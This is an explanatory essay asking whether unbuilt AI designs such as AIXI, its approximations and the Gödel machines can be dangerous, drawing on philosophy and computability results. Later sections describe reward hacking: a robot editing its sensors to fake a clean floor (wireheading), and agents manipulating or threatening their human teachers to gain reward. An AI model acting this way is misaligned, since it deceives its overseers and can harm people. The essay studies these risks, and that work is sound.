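# Can an AI design be dangerous if it is never built or run?

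## What it means to call an unbuilt design dangerous

An AI design describes how an artificial intelligence system would work. It may be an equation, a page of prose or pseudocode (an outline of a program for human readers), and it counts as a design whether or not anybody has built the system. Whether an unbuilt design can be dangerous is a question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how people might prevent it. One view is that a design nobody runs is harmless because it does nothing. The opposing view is that people can rightly call it dangerous already, or that writing it down helps somebody build it.

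The usual example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out exactly what it would do, even with unlimited time and memory. In 2014, commenters argued about AIXI under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One commenter said that nobody had yet discovered anything dangerously "unfriendly", the forum's word for an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. Another replied that somebody had, named AIXI, and offered to download one of its existing cut-down versions, give it free access to a university server and post the logs of its misbehaviour.

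The offer met with some scorn. Several people objected that even the cut-down versions need too much computing power to do anything interesting, and the sceptic asked whether this was the same AIXI that is uncomputable. Somebody answered that with enough processing power one could approximate it to arbitrary precision. That was too generous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the following year that AIXI is not even "limit computable", which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's choices that eventually settles on the right ones. (They did find a limit-computable version whose expected reward falls short of the best by only a small margin.)

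Someone had said that a program as slow and dumb as AIXI threatened nobody, except perhaps itself. One of the people who considered AIXI dangerous had a better reply, which was that the program is slow because it lacks computing power, and that this doesn't show the algorithm is friendly. The commenter who had offered the experiment expected very little to happen on the server, but didn't expect the agent to suddenly develop a moral sense either. The sceptic still argued that these programs are not dangerous, because people do run them and the world is still here. Somebody else asked whether a thing becomes dangerous only once it tries to take over the world.

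The two sides used "dangerous" to mean different things. Calling AIXI dangerous may mean that the design itself causes harm, as a gas leak does. It may mean that the design has *conditional danger*: it would cause harm if somebody built it, gave it enough computing power and connected it to the world. Or it may mean that harm is more likely because somebody has written the design down.

A design can be dangerous in one of these senses without being dangerous in the other. If a chemist works out the formula for a new nerve agent, burns the notes and dies the same night, the formula has conditional danger, but nobody's risk has changed. Conversely, a harmless design might contain a trick that somebody else then uses in a harmful one. The harmless design has then raised the probability of harm without having any conditional danger itself. On LessWrong, the sceptic was mostly denying that AIXI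 harms anyone, while the accusers were mostly asserting that it would if built, so both could be right.

### From specification to running system

A design is several steps away from anything that can act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a series of levels that the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero set out in 2016, running from intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to execution. It illustrates the higher levels with a phone app that blocks nuisance calls, and the same app can also illustrate the lower ones.

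The intention is the customer's wish for an app that blocks calls from call centres. A specification turns the wish into requirements: keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it at fixed intervals, check each incoming call against it, and refuse calls from numbers on it. It leaves open how to search the list. A specification can also require something that no procedure can deliver. AIXI remains a specification because its definition fixes the best action in every situation, but no algorithm can follow that definition exactly.

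An algorithm supplies the procedure that a specification leaves out. For the call filter, it might sort the numbers, look at the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the caller, and repeat. A person could carry out these steps with a pencil, but before a phone can do so, programmers have to write them as source code in a language such as Python or C, and another program has to translate that code into the machine instructions that a processor executes. Many algorithms can satisfy the same specification, and many programs can carry out each algorithm.

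That describes the blacklist app almost completely, but most present-day AI must also be trained, because nobody writes out the rules it follows. A neural network is in effect a very large formula, built from many simple arithmetic units, that turns an input (a recording of the caller's voice, say) into an output ("nuisance" or "let through"). The output depends on numbers inside the formula, called weights, which typically start out random. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the outputs are and adjusting the weights a little to reduce the error. Someone who has the complete source code of an untrained network therefore still lacks the trained weights that make it useful, and with random weights it would sort calls about as well as a coin toss.

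That person needs data and compute. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report. A machine that performs a million billion operations a second would take about three thousand years to do that many.

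Training produces a file of weights. Stored on a disk, the file does nothing, like the paper that first described the network, but it is much closer to running because anyone with the code and suitable hardware can load it. Even a running network may have no way to act. If nobody connects a phone's call filter to the part that accepts and refuses calls, the phone will still ring for callers the filter labels a nuisance.

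The danger also depends on what a program can access. The LessWrong offer included control of the whole server because the program would otherwise have had little means to misbehave. A doubter pointed out that the program could instead be given full control of a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, without losing anything of value. Another commenter noted that any AI connected to a car can be dangerous in every way that a human driver can, including an untrained or drunk one. An AI can cause that kind of harm without great intelligence or bad goals, but it has to be running and able to steer the car.

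### Can an abstract thing cause harm?

Nothing before the running process does anything, but a weights file at least takes up space on a disk, while AIXI's equation does not seem to be located anywhere. Philosophers call things like equations, numbers and games abstract objects, and distinguish them from concrete objects such as rocks and people.

There is no agreed definition of the difference between abstract and concrete objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), the closest to a standard definition is that an abstract object has no location in space and no causal powers. Numbers and functions "make nothing happen". The same is true of chess, as distinct from particular games and sets, so the game of chess can't break a toe the way a marble chessboard can.

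One of the entry's examples closely fits unbuilt designs. John is thinking about the Pythagorean theorem when someone asks what is on his mind, and his thinking is one of the causes of his answer. The theorem is involved in that thinking much as a rock is involved in the event of its hitting a window, but people say that the rock broke the window and don't say that the theorem moved John's lips. On the usual view, AIXI's equation likewise has no effects, although the paper that contains it, the files that hold copies of it, and the beliefs of people who have read it can have them.

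The usual view is incomplete because nobody has said exactly how the rock's part in its event differs from the theorem's part in John's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore treats the criterion as a work in progress. Fiction is a hard case for this view, since Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* seems to be an abstract object but also seems able to affect its readers. Software may be even harder to classify. James Moor, whose position appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computer science, denies that any program is purely abstract, since it always has some physical form, even if only on a sheet of paper. Nurbay Irmak takes software to be an abstract artifact, which has no location but does have a lifespan. It begins when somebody creates it and ends when no copies remain and nobody remembers the algorithm.

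Which of these views is right makes little difference to whether an unbuilt design can cause harm. If Moor is right, a design always comes with a physical copy, and the copy can have effects. If designs are abstract and inert, their copies still have the same effects. Nominalists, who deny that abstract objects exist, recognize only the copies and their readers. Even someone who insists that Kafka's story itself moves people has to admit that it reaches them through printed pages. On all these accounts, any harm passes through something concrete, and the question becomes the ordinary one of who reads the page and what they do next.

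An unbuilt design is inert, but it is still relevant to what a machine would do. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher Chalmers (2012) distinguishes programs, which are arrangements of symbols, from implementations, which are physical systems "with causal heft". A formal computation has rules of the form "in state S, with input I, go to state S′ and give output O′". A physical system implements the computation if its physical states, inputs and outputs can be matched to the formal ones so that, whenever the system is in a state matching S and receives an input matching I, this reliably causes a state matching S′ and an output matching O′. The formal rules therefore constrain every machine that implements them, including machines nobody has made yet, which is why it makes sense to reason about an unbuilt system. The rules do not determine what the outputs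 are connected to, so the harm an output does also depends on the machine's surroundings.

### Danger as a disposition

A bottle of poison is poisonous even if nobody has drunk from it. Philosophers call properties like this, including fragility and solubility, dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object's actual behaviour never seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. The simplest analysis is a conditional: a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For poison, C is somebody swallowing it and M is killing that person. For an AI design with conditional danger, C is somebody building the system, supplying the compute and connecting it to the world, and M is causing harm.

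Rudolf Carnap tried to define "soluble" without using "would". His rule was that if somebody puts a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule works for sugar in water, but it doesn't determine whether a lump that stays dry is soluble, which many philosophers found deeply unsatisfactory. A test for dangerous AI that covers only programs people have run has the same defect. It may show that the cut-down versions of AIXI on GitHub are safe, but it doesn't determine whether the full design is dangerous.

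The comparison with a bottle of poison is imperfect, because the poison exists and its disposition rests on its chemistry, while an unbuilt AI has no chemistry or circuits. A closer parallel is the formula of a poison that nobody has synthesised. Calling the formula dangerous is shorthand for saying that any sample made from it would be deadly. Ordinary language allows for this. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, an essay on the difference between a general type and its particular instances, imagines a song that its composer has stipulated to be three minutes long. The song is still three minutes long even though incompetent musicians perform it twice and get the length wrong both times. In another of the essay's examples, somebody coins the word "notokes" by describing it, and the word starts with an "n" even though the world ends before anyone uses it.

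Calling an AI design conditionally dangerous can mean that every system built to the design would do harm, or only that some would. AIXI's definition fixes the agent's choices once a few details, such as the source of its reward, are settled, so what is true of one exact implementation would be true of the rest. A neural network design leaves the weights open, so the same network might filter nuisance calls or compose fraudulent ones, depending on its training. Unless the training is specified, calling that design conditionally dangerous means only that some version of it would do harm.

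The circumstances must be specified just as carefully. A fragile glass in thick packing material does not break when struck. Some philosophers hold that the glass still has the disposition to break when struck, and that the packing masks it. Others, including Choi and Gundersen according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that the packed glass has only the disposition to break when struck *without* packing. An AI on an isolated computer can be described in either way. Conditional danger follows the more specific wording, which includes compute and a connection to the world in the condition, so the claim makes no prediction when either is missing.

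Nor does a disposition settle how likely the harm is. A crystal goblet in a museum vault is more fragile than the coffee mug in a family kitchen, and the mug is far likelier to be in pieces by the end of the year. For one design, the probability of harm by this route is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{enough compute} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{connected} \mid \text{built, enough compute}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{all three})$$

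Conditional danger concerns only the last factor. If, to use invented numbers, that factor is 0.9 and the others are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is 0.00045, or about one in 2,200. Proving that the system would certainly do harm would raise the 0.9 to 1, but the product would rise only to 0.0005. Cheap compute might raise the 0.1 to 1, which would multiply the product by ten. For AIXI exactly as Hutter defined it, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the last factor is. A computable approximation of AIXI is a different design with its own factors.

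Whether a design's existence raises the probability of harm depends on another quantity, its counterfactual effect. This is the chance of harm given that somebody has written the design, minus the chance if nobody had. It can be close to zero for a design whose product is large, if a rival would have written the same thing a month later. It can also be above zero for AIXI, if reading the definition helps somebody build a different system that does run.

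## AIXI and other designs that cannot be run as written

AIXI's definition takes one line. The agent acts in steps, and at each step it takes an action and then receives an observation (whatever it senses) and a reward (a number). Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule by which AIXI chooses its action at step $n$. In a more compact notation, it reads

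$$\text{action}_n = \arg\max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \max_{a_{n+1}} \sum_{e_{n+1}} \cdots \max_{a_{n+m}} \sum_{e_{n+m}} \left[r_n + \cdots + r_{n+m}\right] \sum_{q \text{ fits}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$ stands for an action, $e$ for what the agent receives in return (an observation together with a reward $r$), and $q$ for a program. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

### The parts of the equation

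The last sum supplies the agent's beliefs about the world. Each $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so it is a hypothesis about how the environment works. The sum includes every program whose output matches all that the agent has seen so far and then continues with the particular future under consideration. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program for about a millionth. This way of weighing hypotheses goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI's learning as a process of elimination in which a program leaves the sum once its output contradicts what the agent observes.

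The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to a point $m$ steps ahead, called the horizon. The operators to its left alternate between "max" and sum. Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each "max" picks the agent's best action given what has happened up to then.

A small game that Veness and colleagues used as a test shows why the two have to alternate. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100 points and opening the other earns 10. Listening costs 1 point and locates the tiger 85% of the time. If the agent opens a door at once, its expected reward is −45. After it listens once, opening the better door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens twice and gets the same answer both times, it can be about 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door is worth about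 +6.7. The best three-step plan is to listen twice, then open a door if the answers agree and listen again if they don't. This earns about 2.7 points on average.

No fixed list of three actions does as well. An agent can find the plan only by working out the best action separately for each thing it might hear, as the alternation does. If the agent could also do nothing without penalty, it would have to look three steps ahead to see any benefit in listening. In this example the agent knows the rules, whereas AIXI has to average over every program that might be running the game.

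### Why no program can compute it

AIXI is uncomputable because nobody can tell in general which programs belong in its sum. The infinite number of programs would not be enough to make it uncomputable, since mathematicians routinely add up infinite series. Suppose a 30-bit program has printed the first five observations correctly and has since run for a year without printing a sixth. It may print the sixth tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can settle such questions. A computer that keeps running all the programs can raise its estimate of the total weight whenever another one prints the right observations, but it cannot determine how much weight is still missing.

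In the 2012 survey, Hutter called AIXI "only limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one. Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may be exactly equally good, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie, so the guesses may switch between them forever. Second, when the horizon is infinite, Hutter's original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops, and whether a program never stops is undecidable. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids the first problem, and a definition that works out value one step at a time avoids the second.

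A program could implement AIXI exactly if AIXI's lifetime were a fixed number of steps, because a finite table could then list the right action for every possible history. As Leike and Hutter note, any finite table is computable. But no general procedure finds the right table, so someone who wrote it down by luck would have no general way to check it.

### AIXItl, the version with limits

A computable variant of AIXI has existed almost as long as AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each at most $t$ units of computing time per step. Each program is a candidate decision-maker that proposes an action and estimates the reward to expect, rather than a hypothesis about the world as in AIXI.

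AIXItl admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their reward, because otherwise a program could be selected at every step by giving an enormous estimate. It finds the proofs by generating every string of a given length and keeping those that are valid proofs. At each step it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no admissible program within the limits gives a higher estimate than AIXItl does. A program that acts well but has no such proof is excluded, even though it might do better than AIXItl.

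The cost per step is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. Suppose that programs may have at most 100 bits. That is about 13 bytes, just enough to store the text "hello, world!". Suppose also that each program needs only a single operation, which is absurdly generous. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second then needs

$$\frac{2^{100}}{10^{18}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 40{,}000 \text{ years}$$

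to choose one action. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more bits in the same time.

These 40,000 years do not include the search for proofs, which happens once, at the start. That search takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, where $l_P$ is the length of the proofs in bits, and Hutter expected proofs to be much longer than the programs they concern. Even with proofs of 200 bits, the same machine would need about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years before its first action. Hutter wrote that a direct implementation would be possible for toy environments at best.

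### The Monte Carlo approximation

Veness and colleagues gave up AIXItl's guarantee and looked for substitutes for the two halves of AIXI's equation, planning and learning, that needed less computation. Their 2011 journal paper describes the best known of the simplified versions of AIXI that people on LessWrong were arguing about in 2014.

The agent planned using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in computer Go. It plays out a limited number of random futures instead of examining every possible one, and spends more of its later samples on the actions that have looked good so far. In tic-tac-toe, with nine actions, 19,683 possible board readings and a horizon of nine steps, a naive calculation would cover about $10^{47}$ futures, but the agent played near-optimally with 2,500 samples per move.

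For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the sum over all programs with a weighted average over *prediction suffix trees*. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the last few bits, using rules like "after 011, a 1 follows three times in four". An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all the trees up to a chosen depth without listing them. It gives simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs.

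Veness and colleagues tried the agent on eight small problems: two mazes, a four-by-four grid, two versions of the tiger game, tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and three-card Kuhn poker. It came close to optimal play on all eight and matched or beat two rival learning algorithms. Good play took no more than 13 seconds of search per move on an eight-core workstation, but the agent needed five million steps of experience to master Kuhn poker.

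The ninth test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent had to find food and avoid four ghosts in a maze. It could sense only the walls next to it, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and the smell of nearby food. It learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

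The settings help explain this. Each turn of Pac-Man took 26 bits to record, and the trees went back 96 bits, so the agent based its predictions on fewer than four past turns. It also planned only four turns ahead. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such an agent to cope with real images or sound.

Researchers are still deriving agents from AIXI, and at least one recent example runs. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally chooses at random. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, as long as its hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. This condition is hard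 to meet because those rewards depend partly on AIQI's own future behaviour.

Kim and Lee then tested a computable version, also built on context tree weighting, on rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and the four-by-four grid. It earned more than the Monte Carlo agent for the same computing time because it does no searching. The older agent was somewhat handicapped, since Kim and Lee cut its samples per move on the grid from 500 to 40 to limit running time, and they acknowledge that it can play optimally with far more compute. All three games came from the earlier paper, but the tests did not include that paper's Pac-Man game. Other recent work is purely theoretical, such as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to agents that pursue goals other than reward.

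### Whether an approximation inherits the danger

Several theorems bear on how agents like AIXI would behave. Suppose that AIXI would do great harm if it could exist. One can then argue that programs that approximate AIXI behave more like it as they get more compute, so a good enough approximation would also do great harm. The wiki entry *AIXI* on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety research, instead concludes from the same mathematics that nobody should treat AIXI as a blueprint for an actual machine, because no program can compute it.

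The inheritance argument for AIXItl is sound but limited. Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. We cannot infer from this how AIXItl would behave with any particular limits. With 60-bit programs, the imaginary machine described earlier could complete a step in about a second, not counting the proof search, but there is no reason to think the resulting agent would be good at anything.

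The argument fails for the Monte Carlo agent. With unlimited compute and no other changes, the Pac-Man player would plan its next four turns perfectly on the basis of the last four, but it would not become AIXI, because most of AIXI's hypotheses cannot be represented by a tree 96 bits deep. A programmer could allow deeper trees with a modest increase in computing time, but each extra bit doubles the number of situations the tree can distinguish, and the agent must encounter a situation to learn what follows it. Veness and colleagues warned that worlds which need large trees would require "prohibitive amounts of experience". So one side of the LessWrong argument was not quite right to say that these programs are harmless only because they lack computing power.

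An approximation does inherit AIXI's aim. The Monte Carlo agent seeks reward in three-card poker just as AIXI would. Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He added that this problem isn't specific to AIXI and would arise with any successful AI. If he's right, the main reasons to worry about an approximation are that it pursues reward and is competent, and the fact that it derives from AIXI adds little.

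A runnable approximation of AIXI can share its aim without matching its competence. Hutter gives the example of code-breaking. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. AIXI would learn to read RSA messages after very little experience, because the rule for decrypting them is short to state and AIXI's equation takes no account of how long a rule takes to carry out. Much of AIXI's ability on paper depends on unlimited computing time, which no runnable approximation has.

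Every AIXI-derived program described so far is too weak to matter, but that is a poor guide to what a later approximation might do, as the history of chess shows. A perfect chess player is easy to define. It searches every continuation to the end of the game and chooses the best move. Nobody will ever run that search. The first programs that searched a small part of the tree played badly, but their successors now beat every human player. Perfect chess is computable in principle and AIXI isn't, but this didn't help chess programmers, who still couldn't run the full search. They succeeded by finding a good substitute that needed far less computation.

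Suffix trees approximate AIXI's sum over programs with little compute, but poorly, and a large neural network might do better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that training a large model to predict data could, in principle, be taken "all the way to the universal limit", given a sufficiently expressive model and a powerful enough training method. Today's language models would then be rough approximations to the learning half of AIXI. It also concedes that AIXI's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, so nobody would have derived these approximations from AIXI's equation.

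This saves the inheritance argument, but it makes "approximation to AIXI" so broad that we learn little about any one system by calling it one. Whether a particular neural network is dangerous depends on what its training has made it pursue, how capable it is and what it can access, and one would have to study the network to find out. AIXI's supposed danger is a reason to study strong reward-seekers in this way.

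### The anvil objection

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the agent to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating the player. An agent like this cannot represent the possibility that its thinking takes place in a box of electronics that a falling anvil would crush. Critics have suggested that it might drop an anvil on itself to see what happens.

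If they are right, a literal AIXI in a robot body might not last long enough to threaten anyone else. Defenders have answered that people believed for centuries in an immaterial soul and still mostly avoided falling objects. But people feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Engineers could imitate pain by lowering the robot's reward whenever its sensors detect damage. Hutter argued similarly in a 2003 paper that a robot has a reason to keep itself in repair, because it receives less reward when it malfunctions. He recognized that this doesn't always work, since a robot with a draining battery may perform perfectly until it stops for good, when it is too late to learn. He concluded that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive.

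Another response is to repair the mathematics, most directly by having the agent predict its own actions in the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in a very simple environment where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never reliably learns to predict the reward. The result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also found that a small change, rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to one, lets the agent learn any environment that doesn't involve chance.

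Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. With it, an agent can consider hypotheses about worlds that contain agents of its own kind. A computer can approximate one such oracle in the limit, so this agent is in one respect closer to being computable than the original AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Hutter, builds on the same device. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else.

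Knowing that it is part of the world can change what an agent does. In one standard puzzle, two identical copies of an agent must separately decide whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Each copy scores higher by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both betray. An ordinary agent treats its choice as independent of its copy's and betrays. An agent that knows it is part of the world can reason that its copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate.

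All these agents still need unlimited compute, so none could be built as specified. But they show that AIXI's inability to model itself as part of the world comes from its particular equation, not from idealised reward-seeking in general. Any program that runs is computable, so the mathematics doesn't stop it from having a hypothesis about a world that contains it. Taking comfort from the anvil problem means inferring how a real agent would behave from how an ideal one does, which is no more reliable here than it was in the argument about inherited danger.

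### The Gödel machine and its Darwinian relative

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known of its environment, and the utility it should maximise. While the problem-solver runs, the searcher looks for a proof that switching to a new program immediately would yield higher expected utility than carrying on as before. If it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which may also replace the proof searcher.

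"Carrying on as before" includes continuing to search for something better, so a proof of this kind also shows that the machine would not do better by waiting. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and initial way of searching.

Unlike AIXI, the Gödel machine is computable, so somebody could build and run one, but it would probably never change itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepted that the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, which in practice means nearly all of them. Suppose a programmer wants to give a coding assistant a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, or the language model might use it badly. Nobody knows how to prove which, so the programmer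 would simply try it.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that modifies its own code and tests the results. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive too, because their descendants may turn out to be useful.

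After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of problems on SWE-bench, up from 20%. This benchmark tests whether agents can fix problems in existing software projects, and Zhang and colleagues used a subset of up to 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the system had given itself more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

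Two comparisons suggest that self-modification and the archive both helped. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The evolved code also improved the results of a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

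The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites much less of itself than the Gödel machine it is named after would. Its language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the procedure for selecting and testing agents. A single run took about two weeks, but the system works, and others have followed it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's descendants are as a group, and an agent that improves its own tools while working on a task.

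The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require proof, and so it lacks a safeguard that Schmidhuber's machine had. Schmidhuber's machine would never adopt a change that its axioms showed to be worse by the measure it was given, although this would protect people only if the measure did. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a change if the modified agent still works, and builds on it if the scores look good. Zhang and colleagues warned that if the tests leave out safety, a loop like this could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. They ran everything in isolated environments with strict time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Still, a runnable version can be riskier than the ideal that inspired it, and the argument about inherited danger does not account for this.

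### What uncomputability rules out

Because AIXI is uncomputable, nobody will ever knowingly run it, and the proofs that it is optimal do not carry over to programs that merely resemble it. AIXItl and the Gödel machine are computable, but they have practical problems. AIXItl would take too long to act, and the Gödel machine would keep running its initial code. A change of method can sometimes solve such problems, as it did for the Gödel machine when Zhang and colleagues used tests instead of proofs.

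AIXI's uncomputability does not limit how good a computable agent can be. A task is uncomputable if no program gets every case exactly right. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, but programmers work this out for particular programs every day. An agent also doesn't need to be perfect to do harm, just as a fraudster can empty a bank account without finding the best possible lie.

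One could still argue that dangerous abilities are themselves uncomputable, perhaps because human brains do something that no computer can. Hutter considered this objection and did not accept it, because the part of the world that matters to people seemed to him mainly computable. The objection is even harder to accept in 2026, when programs already write software, find flaws in encryption and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, all without computing AIXI's equation.

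## What mathematics can show about an agent nobody has built

An agent's definition fixes which actions it prefers, so people can work out some of its behaviour without running it. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) calls this exploratory engineering, a term borrowed from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. Drexler meant the study of what the laws of physics allow, even if nobody can make it yet. In 1959, for example, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that those laws would let someone write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

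Predictions about an unbuilt AI agent rest on its mathematical form instead of the laws of physics. For example, one can prove without seeing its code that a perfect chess player always wins from a winning position. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) hopes to use equations in the same way to describe harmful behaviour in future systems "before they are built", and to find designs that avoid it.

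The comparison with physics makes the argument about AI look a little stronger than it is. Feynman claimed that something was possible, which a single success can prove. The claim that agents of this kind would seize control of their reward is a prediction about all of them, so one example can't prove it, and it applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether real systems will satisfy them.

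Muehlhauser and Hibbard excluded AIXI itself from exploratory engineering because it is uncomputable. They applied the method only to finitely computable variants, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information, and they held that the results they described do not depend on infinite computation. This restriction limits the method to agents that somebody could build in principle, but it is weak, since perfect chess is also finitely computable.

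### Earning reward or faking it

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered agents that each have a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. For a robot, the box might be a program that overwrites its memory, or a photograph taped over its camera.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a daily reward between 0 and 1, depending on how clean its sensors report the floor to be. Honest cleaning earns 0.6 on average. The robot assigns probability $P$ to being able to edit the sensor reading and get a reward of 1 every day. Editing is then worth at least $P$. If the edit would work, cleaning is worth 0.6. If it wouldn't, Ring and Orseau assume the best case for cleaning, which is a reward of 1. Cleaning is therefore worth at most $0.6P + (1 - P)$.

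At $P = 0.5$, editing is worth at least 0.5 and cleaning at most 0.8, which doesn't settle what the robot does. At $P = 0.8$ the figures are 0.8 and 0.68, and the robot edits. In general, if $\bar r$ is the average reward for honest work, the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

which here is about 0.71. Paying the robot better for honest work raises the threshold, but not far enough. With an average of 0.95 the threshold is also about 0.95, and it stays below 1 unless honest work always earns the maximum.

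This argument needs an agent that maximises the reward it receives and is confident that it has a working box. Ring and Orseau assumed this confidence, supposing that their agent had already explored its surroundings and that its estimate of $P$ was high enough. They described their results as "statements" and "arguments" more than as theorems and proofs, and they didn't assume that the agent was computable, since only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy. A computable agent might never find the box, but if it does, it can still work out that 0.8 is more than 0.68. They also noted that the Gödel machine's proof requirement wouldn't help. A proof that a change brings more reward doesn't distinguish earned reward from faked reward.

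Whether an agent would use the box depends heavily on what it maximises. Ring and Orseau found that an agent whose goal concerns what it observes would also use the box, to show itself the observations that count as success. An agent designed to predict its inputs would feed itself something monotonous. But an agent that seeks knowledge has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from data it wrote itself. They concluded that this last agent might be the best suited to general intelligence. It would do what its designers specified, but that wouldn't make it safe, since it might experiment on anything, including people.

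A robot that sat in a dirty kitchen giving itself full marks would be useless, but not obviously dangerous. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare agents like this to the rats in 1950s experiments that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat. The behaviour is usually called *wireheading*, after those experiments. The comparison is partly misleading because, as Ring and Orseau pointed out, the reward-maximiser can still reason and receive information about the world.

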